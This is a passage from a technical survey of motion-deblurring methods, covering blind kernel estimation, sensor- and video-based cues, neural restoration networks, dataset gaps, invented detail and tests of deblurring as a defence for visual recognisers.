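
minimise over x and k: λ Σᵤ [(k * x)(u) − y(u)]² + Σᵤ ( |∂ₕx(u)|^α + |∂ᵥx(u)|^α )

As before, the first sum measures the misfit and the second is the gradient penalty. This is maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which searches for the most probable pair of picture and kernel. The kernel's weights must add up to one. Otherwise the search could keep halving the picture's contrast and doubling the kernel's weights until the picture was blank, since each step lowers the penalty without changing the fit.

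In 2009, Levin, Weiss and colleagues showed in *Understanding and evaluating blind deconvolution algorithms* that this objective usually favours the no-blur solution, even when the weights add up to one. A 5-pixel box blur shows why when α is 1/2, which makes the penalty the sum of the square roots of the brightness differences. Without noise, the true pair and the no-blur pair both fit the frame exactly, so they differ only in their penalty.

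| Detail in one row of pixels | Penalty if sharp | Penalty after the blur | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 × √0.2 = 2.24 | sharp |
| Bright line, 1 pixel wide | 2 | 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 | blurred |
| Bright line, 2 pixels wide | 2 | 4 × √0.2 = 1.79 | blurred |
| Bright line, 3 pixels wide | 2 | 6 × √0.2 = 2.68 | sharp |

The step has a lower penalty than the ramp it blurs into, as it did when the kernel was known. But blur turns the one-pixel line into a faint bar with a height of 0.2, which still has only one rise and one fall, so the bar has a lower penalty than the sharp line.

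Photographs contain far more fine texture than strong edges. A one-pixel line with a contrast of 0.04, or about 10 brightness levels, has a penalty of 0.40 if sharp and 0.18 if blurred. Blurring six such lines lowers the total penalty by more than blurring a full black-to-white edge raises it.

Levin and colleagues confirmed this on a real photograph, using the same penalty and a Gaussian blur. The blurred version had the lower penalty in 97% of 15×15-pixel windows and in all 45×45-pixel windows. The few exceptions were next to strong edges.

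### Averaging over possible sharp pictures

Fergus, Singh and colleagues had already run into this problem in *Removing Camera Shake from a Single Photograph* (2006). Their first attempt at MAP estimation produced either a picture with only two tones or a kernel that removed no blur. They then looked for the kernel with the highest total probability over all the sharp pictures that could have produced the frame, rather than for the best single picture.

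This total favours kernels that blur, because more pictures fit the frame under them. With the no-blur kernel, only pictures almost identical to the frame fit. A 5-pixel box blur erases stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, so a picture can contain those stripes at any strength and still fit. More generally, if the blur leaves a fraction |H| of a pattern's contrast and the fit may be off by ε, the pattern's strength can lie anywhere in a range 2ε/|H| wide, which is 20 times wider for |H| = 0.05 than for |H| = 1.

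The heaviest blur doesn't automatically win, because the kernel must also explain the detail still visible in the frame. Levin and colleagues derive the balance for a simple Gaussian prior:

|H(f)|² = (|Y(f)|² − noise power) / expected power of a sharp picture, or 0 if that is negative

Suppose a typical sharp picture has a strength of 40 at some frequency, the noise has a strength of 4, and the frame's power there is 20. The estimate is (20 − 16) / 1,600 = 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05, so the blur has left 5% of the contrast. The formula can't show whether the blur also swapped light and dark. It also relies on the scene being typical, because a scene that never contained stripes at that frequency gives the same result as one where blur removed them.

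To compare the approaches, Levin and colleagues applied a 5-pixel box blur to 1,000 strips from a photograph, each 10 pixels long, and tried every box width from 1 to 7. The joint search gave a width of 1, which means no blur. Averaging gave the correct width of 5, even with the Gaussian prior, which describes photographs poorly. Twenty strips were enough to identify the width reliably, although a real kernel has many more unknowns.

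The exact average takes too long to calculate for a whole photograph, so Fergus and colleagues approximated it. Levin and colleagues compared methods on 32 photographs with real blur, and this one clearly outperformed the alternatives. In one example, its restoration error was 1.7 times the error with the true kernel, compared with 15.2 times for the joint search. But the user had to choose a part of the picture with plenty of edges, set a maximum kernel size, and say whether the blur was mainly horizontal or vertical. An automatic defence would need a way to make those choices without a user.

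### Predicting edges, from coarse to fine

The joint search works near strong edges, so another remedy is to estimate the kernel from those edges alone. In *Fast Motion Deblurring*, Cho and Lee (2009) alternate between roughly restoring the picture and estimating the kernel. After each restoration, they smooth away small details, sharpen the remaining edges and discard weak ones. They use the resulting edges only to estimate the kernel, not in the final picture.

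In the step example, the blurred row rises by 0.2 five times. The software predicts a sharp step, which rises once, by 1. The kernel that turns the single rise into the five smaller ones has five weights of 0.2, which is correct.

The software has to remove small details because they distort the prediction. For example, blur can turn a one-pixel line into a bar five pixels wide with perfectly sharp sides. A kernel estimate based on those sides would wrongly show no camera motion.

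Estimating a large blur also requires a good starting point, so both Cho and Lee and Fergus and colleagues work from coarse to fine. Shrinking the frame to one-eighth of its width and height reduces a 20-pixel blur to 2.5 pixels, which a very small kernel can describe. The software enlarges that estimate, uses it as the starting point at the next size, and repeats until it reaches full resolution. Cho and Lee's method took a few seconds for a moderately sized picture, about a tenth of the time earlier methods needed, with comparable quality.

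In a related approach, *Correcting Camera Shake by Incremental Sparse Approximation* (2013) first limits the sharp picture to its few strongest edges. This makes the no-blur kernel very unlikely, because that kernel would leave most of the changes in the frame unexplained.

Levin and colleagues' result seemed to leave the success of such methods unexplained, since many of them still search for a single best pair. Cho and Lee (2016) offer an explanation in *Convergence Analysis of MAP based Blur Kernel Estimation*. If the penalty is strong enough, the picture that minimises the objective is a simplified drawing with flat areas and a few edges, without the fine texture that favoured the blurred answer.

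They also lowered the exponent α to 0.1. In the earlier example, the penalty for the step is then 1 if sharp and 4.26 if blurred, and the penalty for the one-pixel line is 2 if sharp and 1.70 if blurred. The line still favours the wrong answer, but it now takes 11 full-contrast lines to outweigh one edge. For one test picture, the objective was 51.9 with the true kernel and 74.7 with the no-blur kernel. The true kernel also gave the lower objective for most of the 672 pictures in two datasets, provided the penalty had a suitable strength. For some pictures, the no-blur kernel gave the lower objective at almost every strength, and too strong a penalty erased the edges as well.

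### Priors that recognise blur

Another remedy uses a property that blur nearly always changes in the same direction. *Blind Image Deblurring Using Dark Channel Prior* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2016) uses the dark channel, which assigns to each pixel the lowest value in any colour within a surrounding patch, here 35 pixels wide. Blur mixes dark pixels with brighter neighbours, so these minimum values rise or stay the same. The method penalises every pixel whose dark channel is not zero.

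In a sharp picture of a black line one pixel wide on a white wall, every patch that contains the line has a minimum of 0 and adds no penalty. A 5-pixel blur raises the line's darkest value to 0.8, so all those patches then add a penalty. The prior therefore favours the sharp picture in a case where the gradient penalty favours the blurred one.

In 3,200 images, Pan and colleagues found far more zeros in the dark channels of sharp pictures than in those of blurred ones. On blurred text, their restorations averaged 27.9 decibels, compared with 26.2 for the best other general method and 28.8 for one designed for text. The dark channel prior doesn't help if the scene contains no dark pixels, as in fog. It also can't distinguish sharp images from blurred ones if large areas stay black after blurring, because most patches still have a minimum of zero.

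Nguyen, Pauwels and Weiss (2025), in *How Diffusion Prior Landscapes Shape the Posterior in Blind Deconvolution*, found that diffusion models favour blurred images over sharp ones, even though the models have learned what photographs look like. The researchers blurred 100 images by increasing amounts and calculated how probable each was under several models. The probability rose steadily with the blur, even for images from the training data. A model trained on black-and-white handwritten digits showed the opposite trend, so the preference seems to come from natural photographs and not from the network's design.

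The no-blur solution therefore still scores best overall, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that the true pair can be a local optimum, where a search that starts close enough will stop. They recommend starting from the largest plausible kernel and shrinking it, because a search that starts with too small a kernel tends to end at the no-blur solution. In their tests, the local optimum was more distinct for motion blur than for Gaussian blur, but it disappeared when the noise was strong.

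### Kernels that vary across the frame

All these methods begin by assuming that a single kernel describes the blur across the whole picture. Fergus and colleagues tested this by asking eight people to photograph a whiteboard with a dot in each corner, using a one-second exposure. The four smears in each photo looked very similar. Levin and colleagues did a similar test and saw clear differences between the corners, which they attributed to the camera rolling around its line of sight. The assumption can therefore hold for some handheld shots but not others.

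For a rotating camera, it is more economical to estimate the camera's path than a kernel for each pixel. Carbajal, Almansa and Musé (2025), in *Blur2seq*, describe the path by three angles at each instant:

y(u) = (1/N) Σₜ x(Rₜ(u)), for t = 1 to N

Rₜ gives the position in the sharp picture that pixel u records at instant t. With 25 instants, 75 numbers define every kernel in the frame. A patch of clear sky contains almost no information about its own kernel, but the buildings below it can determine the camera's path, which defines the kernels for both.

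Blur2Seq first uses one neural network to predict the camera's path from the blurred picture, and a second to restore the picture using that path. It then blurs the restored picture again, compares the result with the original blurred one, and adjusts the path to reduce the difference. On synthetic pictures made with camera movements recorded by a gyroscope, this adjustment raised accuracy from 21.99 to 23.87 decibels, which cuts the squared error by about a third. The next best method, which builds each pixel's kernel by mixing a small set of basic kernels, reached 22.11 decibels.

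Comparing the result with the original frame alone is not enough to identify the blur, because a solution with no blur would match that frame perfectly. Blur2Seq avoids this solution through its starting estimate and the limits on what its networks can produce. An older method that also estimates a camera path drifted towards no blur on one highly textured photograph.

Carbajal and colleagues also retrained NAFNet, a network that restores pictures without estimating a kernel, on their own simulated camera shake. The table gives accuracy in decibels. The Köhler and RealBlur pictures contain real blur.

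| Method | Synthetic shake | Köhler | RealBlur |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAFNet, original training | 21.25 | 25.97 | 28.32 |
| NAFNet, retrained | 23.27 | 30.82 | 28.71 |
| Blur2Seq | 23.46 | 29.62 | 29.01 |

Retraining NAFNet closed most of its gap with Blur2Seq, and NAFNet did better on the Köhler pictures, where the blur varies little across the frame. Close results can't be ranked reliably, because Blur2Seq's score on the synthetic pictures is 23.46 here but 23.87 in the main comparison. On RealBlur, adjusting the path apparently did not help, with scores of 29.08 before and 29.01 after.

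Other systems estimate a kernel for each region. *Generative Latent Kernel Modeling for Blind Motion Deblurring* (2025) starts with one kernel for the whole picture, then refines a separate copy for each region, which helps where a region has few distinctive features. *BAM! Bayesian Anything Model* (2026) estimates the varying blur first and keeps it fixed while restoring the picture, so later steps can't correct a bad estimate.

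A camera path can't describe the blur of a cyclist who moves independently of the camera. Software can instead assume that each pixel's blur is a short straight line, which needs only a length and a direction. It requires neighbouring pixels to have similar lines, except at the outlines of objects. But the software has to find those outlines in the blurred frame, where the blur has mixed the cyclist with the road.

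### What neighbouring frames add

Video provides two further clues. The first is optical flow, which gives the direction of each object's blur and, if the exposure time is known, its length. This gives a kernel for every moving object without searching among sharp images, so the estimate is not biased towards the no-blur solution.

The calculation assumes that each object moves steadily. Flow misses movement that reverses within the exposure, so the software might predict no blur for a vibrating camera. Flow estimates are also least reliable in blurred frames, so software may have to alternate between estimating the motion and restoring the frames. If frames are missing from the clip, the calculated blur is too long.

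The second clue is that two frames of the same scene can have different blur. Let the frames be y₁ = k₁ * x and y₂ = k₂ * x, aligned and without noise. Blurring each frame with the other's kernel must then give the same result:

k₂ * y₁ = k₁ * y₂

The sharp picture no longer appears in the equation, and only the kernels are unknown. If the blur lengths are 5 and 4 pixels, the no-blur solution fails because it would require the two frames to be identical.

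Frames with different blur lengths are not always enough to identify the blur kernels. A 10-pixel box blur is the same as a 5-pixel box blur followed by a double image with a gap of 5 pixels. Frames with blurs of 5 and 10 pixels could therefore also show a scene that was already soft, filmed once without blur and once with a double image.

### What motion sensors add

A gyroscope measures the camera's rotation directly, regardless of the scene. Software adds up the readings to get the camera's angle at each instant, then multiplies by the focal length to get the image's displacement. The time the image spends at each position gives the blur kernel. *Fast Motion Deblurring Using Sensor-Aided Motion Trajectory Estimation* (Lee, Chae and colleagues, 2014) builds kernels from inertial sensor readings in this general way.

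Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the exposure is 1/50 second. The camera pans at 0.3 radians per second for the first half of the exposure and 0.1 radians per second for the second half. The image moves 3 pixels and then 1 pixel, so the kernel is 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2. Optical flow would give the total displacement but not the change in speed.

Small errors in the gyroscope's readings or timing make the calculated blur inaccurate. If the gyroscope reads 0.05 radians a second too high throughout, the calculated blur is a pixel too long. If its clock is 10 milliseconds out, the software misses half the exposure and uses movement from before or after it instead. Carbajal and colleagues give the need for precise timing as a reason such methods are often impractical.

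*Gyro-based Neural Single Image Deblurring* (2024) identifies the distance between the gyroscope and the camera as another source of error. Its network, GyroDeblurNet, refines the gyroscope data before using them to remove the blur. Such a network is hard to train because it may learn to ignore unreliable readings and use only the image. A gyroscope also can't measure the camera's sideways movement or the motion of a passing car.

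An event camera avoids some of these limits by reporting brightness changes at individual pixels as they happen, which lets it track motion within a single exposure. *Event-Based Motion Estimation via Oriented Distance Fields* (2026) calculates the blur kernel from such a track. Sensor noise and limited bandwidth still distort the kernel, so the restoration network trains on deliberately inaccurate kernels. This approach needs hardware that ordinary video cameras don't have.

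### When estimation fails

Some scenes and movements leave too little evidence to identify the kernel. The last column of the table contains inferences from how the methods work, except for the false sensor readings, which researchers have produced in experiments.

| Condition | Why the estimate fails | Could an attacker cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Little texture | A flat area looks the same after any blur, and a straight edge shows only the blur across it | Partly, by attacking when the view is plain or by blurring along the main edges |
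| Repeated patterns | A shift by one full repeat changes nothing | Yes, by placing a printed pattern in view |
| Small, fast objects | The smear covers few pixels and always includes background | Yes, by editing the frames to give a small object its own blur |
| Long exposures | The motion has time to bend or reverse, and bright lights clip | Partly, by dimming the scene so that the camera lengthens its exposure |
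| Wrong sensor readings | The software calculates a path the picture did not follow | Yes, with sound aimed at the motion sensor |

Repeated patterns can hide blur completely. If a fence repeats every 10 pixels, a double image offset by 10 pixels places each slat exactly on top of the next. The fence looks sharp, but a cyclist in front of it appears twice. An estimator that estimates the kernel from the fence would find no blur.

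The blur kernel of a small object is hard to estimate because the object's light is spread thinly over the background. A ball 10 pixels wide with a 40-pixel blur leaves a streak 49 pixels long, and even in the middle of the streak only a quarter of the light comes from the ball. The software has to estimate the ball, its kernel and the background from that one faint streak.

Motion blur turns a small light into a streak that traces the blur's path, and Cho and Lee (2016) show that such streaks can guide the kernel estimate. But bright lights can also clip pixels, which then no longer follow the convolution formula. In *Robust Kernel Estimation With Outliers Handling for Image Deblurring*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2016) found that most leading methods may return the no-blur kernel when a frame contains many such outliers. An attacker could probably exploit this by shining lights at the camera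 or adding bright specks to the frames.

False sensor readings could have the same effect in a stabilised camera. The software would normally subtract the stabiliser's correction from the measured rotation, since only the remainder should blur the picture. If sound causes both a false rotation reading and the correction for it, the two cancel in the calculation, and the software predicts a sharp frame even though the correction has blurred it.

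An attacker who edits the frames has more freedom than any of these conditions requires. ABA can give neighbouring pixels different accumulation weights, so no single kernel or camera path fits the frame, and requiring neighbouring kernels to be similar would exclude the correct answer. The attacker also doesn't need a badly wrong kernel, because if the estimator returns the no-blur solution, the defence passes the attacked frame to the recogniser unchanged.

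## Deblurring with neural networks

A deblurring network learns from thousands of pairs of blurred and sharp pictures, then turns a new blurred frame directly into a sharp one, usually without an explicit blur kernel. This avoids the ringing that a wrong kernel causes, and the network can handle blur that varies across the frame. However, it works best on blur like that in its training pairs, and its output is a guess wherever the blur has completely erased a pattern.

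### Training on averaged frames

A single camera can't take a sharp and a blurred picture of the same moment, so Nah, Kim and Lee (2016), in *Deep Multi-scale Convolutional Neural Network for Dynamic Scene Deblurring*, made both from high-speed video. They filmed at 240 frames a second and averaged 7 to 13 successive frames to make each blurred picture, which simulates an exposure of roughly 1/34 to 1/18 second. They used the middle frame as the sharp target. The resulting GoPro dataset, named after the camera, has 2,103 pairs for training and 1,111 for testing. Researchers still build new datasets this way.

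During training, the network restores a blurred picture, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mean squared error. This is the average, over all pixels, of

(restored value − target value)²

Researchers usually report the error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

A PSNR of 30 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 8 brightness levels on a 0 to 255 scale. Each additional 3 dB roughly halves the squared error. The decibel scores given earlier for blind deconvolution are also PSNRs.

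A network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of the plausible sharp values. Suppose a blurred pixel could equally well have come from a sharp value of 0 or 200. Predicting 100 gives a squared error of 10,000 every time. Picking 0 or 200 at random is wrong by 200 half the time, which gives an average squared error of 20,000. Training therefore favours 100, and the network outputs smooth grey where the blur has erased a pattern.

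### Assumptions behind the averaging

Nah and colleagues had to undo the camera's tone curve before averaging. They did not know the exact curve, so they approximated it as light to the power 1/2.2.

Clipped highlights are harder to correct. Suppose a street lamp is ten times brighter than the sensor's limit, and its image crosses a dark pixel during one of nine frames. In a real long exposure, the pixel's average light is 10/9 of the limit, so it is pure white. But the short frame has already clipped the lamp to the limit, so the pixel's average in the training picture is only 1/9 of the limit. That is stored as about 94 out of 255, and the lamp leaves a dim streak instead of a white one.

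Synthetic blurred pictures also have much less noise than ordinary night-time footage, because high-speed filming needs plenty of light and averaging nine frames cuts their random noise to a third. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GS-RealBlur*, list unrealistic noise and missing saturation among the main differences between synthetic and real blur.

Kupyn, Martyniuk and colleagues (2019), in *DeblurGAN-v2*, interpolated the video from 240 to 3,840 frames a second before averaging, to avoid the artefacts that gaps between frames leave. Networks trained this way produced better-looking pictures, although the PSNR hardly changed.

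Using the middle frame as the target assumes that it lies at the centre of the blur. Al Shafi and Suma (2026), in *Revisiting Ground-Truth Synthesis from High-Speed Video*, prove that this is guaranteed only if the number of frames is odd and they are evenly spaced. With eight frames, the target is off-centre by 1/14 of the blur length, or 2 pixels for a 28-pixel blur. A straight streak doesn't show which way the object moved, so a network can't learn the direction of this shift. The output with the smallest squared error is a faint double image, with the two copies shifted in opposite directions.

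In a test with a simple linear filter, the eight-frame average reduced restoration quality by 0.42 dB at blur lengths of 16 to 32 pixels. Uneven frame timing reduced it by only about 0.05 dB, but was common. Of 51 iPhone clips labelled as 240 frames a second, 19 were recorded at about 176, at irregular intervals. The shift caused by averaging an even number of frames doesn't show up on a dataset's own test set, because the test targets have the same offset.

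### Regression and adversarial training

Nah and colleagues' network restores a picture from coarse to fine, as many kernel estimators do. It first sharpens a copy at a quarter of the width and height, uses the result to help restore a half-size copy, and then repeats the process at full size. The training loss combines the squared errors at all three sizes. On GoPro, the network scored 29.08 dB and took 3.09 seconds a picture, compared with 24.64 dB and 20 minutes for an earlier method that estimates a kernel for each patch.

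Adversarial training discourages the smooth grey patches that minimising squared error tends to produce. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish restored pictures from truly sharp ones, while the deblurring network learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as sharp. When Nah and colleagues added a small adversarial term to their loss, PSNR fell from 28.62 to 28.45 dB, but structural similarity rose slightly.

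DeblurGAN-v2 trains its deblurring network to minimise

0.5 × pixel error + 0.006 × feature error + 0.01 × adversarial loss

The pixel error is the mean squared error. The feature error compares the features that an image classifier extracts from the restored and sharp pictures, so it measures differences in texture and shape rather than in single pixels. One branch of the discriminator evaluates the whole picture, and another evaluates small patches. The discriminator scores how much more realistic sharp pictures look than restored ones on average, which makes training more stable.

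DeblurGAN-v2 saves time by extracting features at several scales in one pass instead of processing several copies of the picture. It scored 29.55 dB on GoPro in 0.35 seconds with a large feature network, and 28.03 dB in 0.04 seconds with a very small one.

### Transformers and video networks

A transformer can use distant parts of a picture to restore a blurred region. Comparing every pixel with every other would be far too slow, since a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has about 850 billion pairs. Restormer instead compares feature channels, each of which covers the whole picture, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* reports GoPro scores of 32.92 dB for Restormer and 33.69 dB for NAFNet. Attention is evidently not essential, since NAFNet is a convolutional network.

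Video networks also use neighbouring frames. Some estimate optical flow and use it to align the neighbours with the current frame before combining them. Because flow estimates are unreliable in blurred frames, others learn to match features without calculating flow, or carry features forward from one frame to the next. None of these methods can recover a pattern that blur has removed from every frame.

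### Diffusion models and event cameras

A diffusion model deblurs video by removing noise, using the blurred frames as a guide. *RealVDeblur* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Wan2.1, a pretrained video generation model. Wan2.1 normally compresses neighbouring frames together, which works well when they differ little, but blur often changes abruptly from one frame to the next. Encoding each frame separately raised PSNR by 4.87 dB on a dataset of real blur.

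The model originally needed 50 steps to restore a frame. Jin and colleagues trained a one-step version to match its output, which cut the time from 3.53 to 0.15 seconds per frame. PSNR rose from 28.02 to 28.76 dB. They attribute the increase to the extra training, which also compared the output with sharp frames pixel by pixel.

The brightness changes that an event camera reports also make it possible to calculate a pixel's sharp value from its blurred one. Suppose a pixel has brightness L for the first half of the exposure, and events show that it then doubles to 2L for the second half. The blurred value is the average of the two, 1.5L, so if the blurred value is 150, L is 100.

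Event-camera readings are noisy, which is one reason to combine them with a trained network, as *Event-guided Multi-patch Network with Self-supervision for Non-uniform Motion Deblurring* (2023) does. The GoPro dataset contains no event recordings, so researchers have to simulate events to train such a network on it.

### The gap between synthetic and real blur

Like RealBlur, the BSD and RSBlur datasets pair a long and a short exposure of the same scene. In all three, a beam splitter sends the same light to two cameras.

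In *Toward Generalizable Deblurring*, Gao, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Restormer on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. The table gives PSNR in decibels. GS-Blur is a synthetic dataset made by rebuilding real scenes in 3D and averaging views along random camera paths.

| Training data | GoPro | RealBlur | BSD | RSBlur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoPro (synthetic) | 32.92 | 28.96 | 24.43 | 29.30 |
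| RealBlur (real) | 24.50 | 32.09 | 28.78 | 29.65 |
| BSD (real) | 27.27 | 29.64 | 33.75 | 30.45 |
| RSBlur (real) | 27.55 | 30.41 | 30.85 | 32.98 |
| GS-Blur (synthetic) | 28.51 | 30.06 | 31.24 | 32.01 |

Training on GoPro instead of BSD lowered the score on BSD by 9.32 dB, which means more than eight times the squared error.

Training on real images doesn't solve the problem by itself. On both BSD and RSBlur, the network trained on the synthetic GS-Blur dataset did better than those trained on a real dataset other than the one being tested. Gao and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than realism. Blur is mostly horizontal in GoPro and mostly vertical in RealBlur, while GS-Blur covers many directions and lengths. Exposure times also differ between datasets, with 1 to 24 milliseconds in BSD and 500 milliseconds in RealBlur.

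Chen and colleagues tested the effect of realism more directly. They filmed scenes with a handheld phone to record real blur, and again with the phone on a stabilising mount to obtain sharp footage. They built a 3D model from the sharp footage, which gave them a sharp view from the position of each blurred frame. They then trained one network on the real blur and another on synthetic blur of the same scenes.

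On RealBlur, these networks scored 27.48 and 27.11 dB, while a network trained on RealBlur itself scored 28.89 dB. Realistic blur therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap. These scores can't be compared with those in the table because scores depend on the test procedure. For example, Restormer trained and tested on RealBlur scored 29.27 dB in Chen and colleagues' tests and 32.09 dB in Gao and colleagues' tests.

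Mixing datasets helps only if training follows a suitable order. When Gao and colleagues trained Restormer on all three real datasets at once, it scored 30.83 dB on RealBlur, 31.99 on BSD and 31.24 on RSBlur, each lower than when it was trained on the matching dataset alone. Training first on varied synthetic blur raised the scores to 32.11, 33.62 and 33.65.

Video networks also struggle with unfamiliar blur. Jin and colleagues tested several on real footage, including the FEVD dataset of blurred videos. They trained RealVDeblur on about 2,000 rendered 3D scenes and 3,000 high-speed clips.

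| Video network | Training data | BSD | RealBlur | RSBlur | FEVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESTRNN | BSD | 31.39 | 26.90 | 30.26 | 28.76 |
| RVRT | GoPro | 26.06 | 26.00 | 28.53 | 27.65 |
| BSSTNet | GoPro | 20.90 | 25.09 | 28.03 | 25.43 |
| RealVDeblur | Varied synthetic blur | 28.76 | 27.55 | 32.70 | 28.90 |

ESTRNN had an advantage on BSD because it was trained on that dataset. RealVDeblur had the highest PSNR on the other three datasets. Blur chosen by an attacker may differ from all these training sets even more than ordinary real blur does.

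### Invented detail

When blur erases a pattern, a generative network can fill the gap with realistic detail that was never there. For *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people to rate 7,080 pictures restored by 20 models. Diffusion models sometimes added too much detail, while generative adversarial networks and models trained for high PSNR never did. Most restorations of text, small faces and crowds were unacceptable.

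Such errors are easy to measure in text, because software can check whether the restored words are correct. *Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* (2025) did this for photographs damaged by a mixture of blur, shrinking, noise and compression. The table shows results for the mildest damage. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed text and false detections.

| Picture | Finding text | Reading text |
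|---|---|---|
| Sharp original | 89.4 | 71.8 |
| Damaged | 44.4 | 24.3 |
| Restored by DiffBIR | 64.9 | 23.1 |
| Restored by SeeSR | 65.7 | 20.2 |
| Restored by SUPIR | 46.4 | 14.6 |
| Restored by TeReDiff | 69.3 | 26.6 |

DiffBIR, SeeSR and SUPIR, which are general diffusion restorers, made text easier to find but harder to read, presumably because they drew crisp, letter-like shapes that spelled the wrong words. All eight general restorers tested lowered the reading score at this level. At the most severe level, four of them raised it from 12.2 to at most 13.9. TeReDiff, which recognises the text while restoring it and uses the recognised text to guide the restoration, did better at every level.

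Restoration models can produce poorly legible text even when they are given the correct words. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Diffusion Transformer for High-fidelity Text-Aware Image Restoration*, gave two models the true text of each picture. The better model's output still had a reading score of only 43.2 for the mildest damage and 30.9 for the most severe.

In practice, a system must also read the words in the damaged picture. *Omni-H3-Image* (2026) describes a restorer that withholds text guidance when its confidence in its reading is low. In one range of low-confidence cases, about 70% of the readings were wrong, including one that turned "service" into "savos". Lowering the confidence threshold would have passed these errors on to the restored picture.

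A restored face can look clean but resemble a different person, so *LAFR* (2025) uses a face-recognition network to compare faces before and after restoration. *HDRFace* (2026) shows that details can be wrong even when the person is still recognisable. In one example, the model invented or over-sharpened the teeth, the corners of the eyes and the earrings.

One wrong character on a number plate identifies a different car, and *LP-LLM* (2026) warns that restorers often draw realistic but incorrect strokes that mislead plate readers. Restoration can still help. In *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025), a plate reader got every character right on 85.2% of high-resolution plates but only 2.2% of low-resolution ones. With five restored pictures of each plate and a vote on each character, the two best results on footage from the lower-resolution camera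 were 22.7% and 23.5%. These plates were small and unclear, but not specifically motion-blurred.

A high PSNR doesn't rule out such mistakes, because it is based on the error averaged over the whole frame. Suppose a network restores a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels with a PSNR of 33 dB, then changes an 8 on a number plate into a 3. If that makes 30 pixels wrong by 200 levels each, the PSNR falls only to 32.8 dB.

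Naturalness scores such as BRISQUE are no more reliable, since they are calculated without the true image. On GoPro, Gao and colleagues' diffusion model had a worse PSNR than an earlier model, HI-Diff (25.21 dB compared with 33.33 dB), but a better BRISQUE score (39.7 compared with 46.4, where lower is better).

Invented detail could explain part of the low PSNR. In the earlier example, choosing randomly between two plausible values gave twice the squared error of using the grey halfway between them, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB. The model also compresses the picture heavily before restoring it, so detail lost in compression may account for some of the low PSNR too.

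*HalluGen* (2025) deliberately produces invented details so that researchers can test whether a quality measure detects them. A measure designed for this task raised the detection score by 0.25, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Flicker and delay

A network that restores each frame separately may render the same character differently, for example as a B in one frame and an 8 in the next. Researchers measure this flicker by comparing the optical flow in the restored video with that in the sharp original. On RSBlur, RealVDeblur had a flow error of 1.30, compared with 3.24 for ESTRNN and 14.59 for ShiftNet trained on GoPro. But a low flow error doesn't show that the detail is correct, since a wrong digit that stays the same in every frame doesn't flicker. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that RealVDeblur can distort small text even when the blur is moderate.

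RealVDeblur takes 0.15 seconds to restore a frame, so it could process only about one in five frames of live video at 30 frames a second. The smallest version of DeblurGAN-v2 ran slightly below 30 frames a second in 2019 and would probably reach that rate on a current graphics card. However, it processes each frame separately, so it does nothing to prevent flicker.

Faster hardware can't remove the delay from waiting for later frames. RealVDeblur uses a window of 20 frames, which extends up to 10 frames past the one it is restoring. At 30 frames a second, this means waiting a third of a second, during which a car moving at 15 metres a second travels 5 metres. A window of five frames would need only two later frames, or 67 milliseconds, but Jin and colleagues found that it left some blur. A network that carries information forward only from past frames avoids the wait, but it can't use a sharp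 frame that arrives just after a blurred one.

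## Testing deblurring as a defence

Deblurring works as a defence only if the recogniser makes fewer mistakes on the restored frames than on the blurred ones. A higher PSNR doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have to run the recogniser on the frames before and after restoration. Most of these tests use ordinary blur and involve no attacker.

### Recognition before and after

For tracking, Guo and colleagues tested two deblurring networks with seven trackers on their benchmark of videos at several levels of blur. The networks were DeblurGAN, the predecessor of DeblurGAN-v2, and SRN, which restores a picture from coarse to fine. When DeblurGAN was applied to every frame, the trackers usually did worse than on the blurred video. The loss shrank as the blur grew heavier, and one tracker, fDSST, did slightly better at the heaviest level. SRN slightly improved most trackers, with the largest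 gains being 2.4% for STRCF and 1.8% for ECO. It also helped mainly with heavy blur.

Light blur made most trackers more accurate in the same benchmark, so deblurring may remove that benefit. Deblurring was most useful at the heaviest blur level, which exceeds what a normal camera can record.

This suggests deblurring only some frames. Guo and colleagues first ran each tracker on each frame with and without deblurring and kept whichever result was closer to the object's true position. Every tracker improved considerably, but a real system doesn't know the true position, so these gains are an upper limit.

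Guo and colleagues then built a practical version around DeblurGAN's discriminator, which scores how sharp a picture looks. If the scores before and after deblurring differ by more than 2.5, the system uses the deblurred frame. Otherwise it uses whichever version gives the more confident match. On 80 scenes they had not used to adjust the discriminator, six of the seven trackers improved, one of them by 9.3%. The method deblurs the search area of every frame before choosing, so it saves no time. Deblurring took 0.05 seconds per frame on their hardware, which alone limits tracking to 20 frames a second.

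A robot can also use a camera to work out where it is by matching the current view to pictures from an earlier trip. In *On Motion Blur and Deblurring in Visual Place Recognition*, Ismagilov, Ferrarini and colleagues (2024) tested nine methods for this task with three deblurring networks. They filmed three driving routes in Italy at 240 frames a second and averaged between 10 and 240 frames to make each blurred picture. The table shows results for two methods on a route where the lighting and viewpoint also changed. A score of 1 is perfect.

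| Method | Deblurring | Sharp | 10 frames | 60 frames | 120 frames | 240 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPlace | None | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| CosPlace | DeblurGAN-v2 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| CosPlace | FFTFormer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CosPlace | GShift-Net | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Patch-NetVLAD | None | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
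| Patch-NetVLAD | DeblurGAN-v2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
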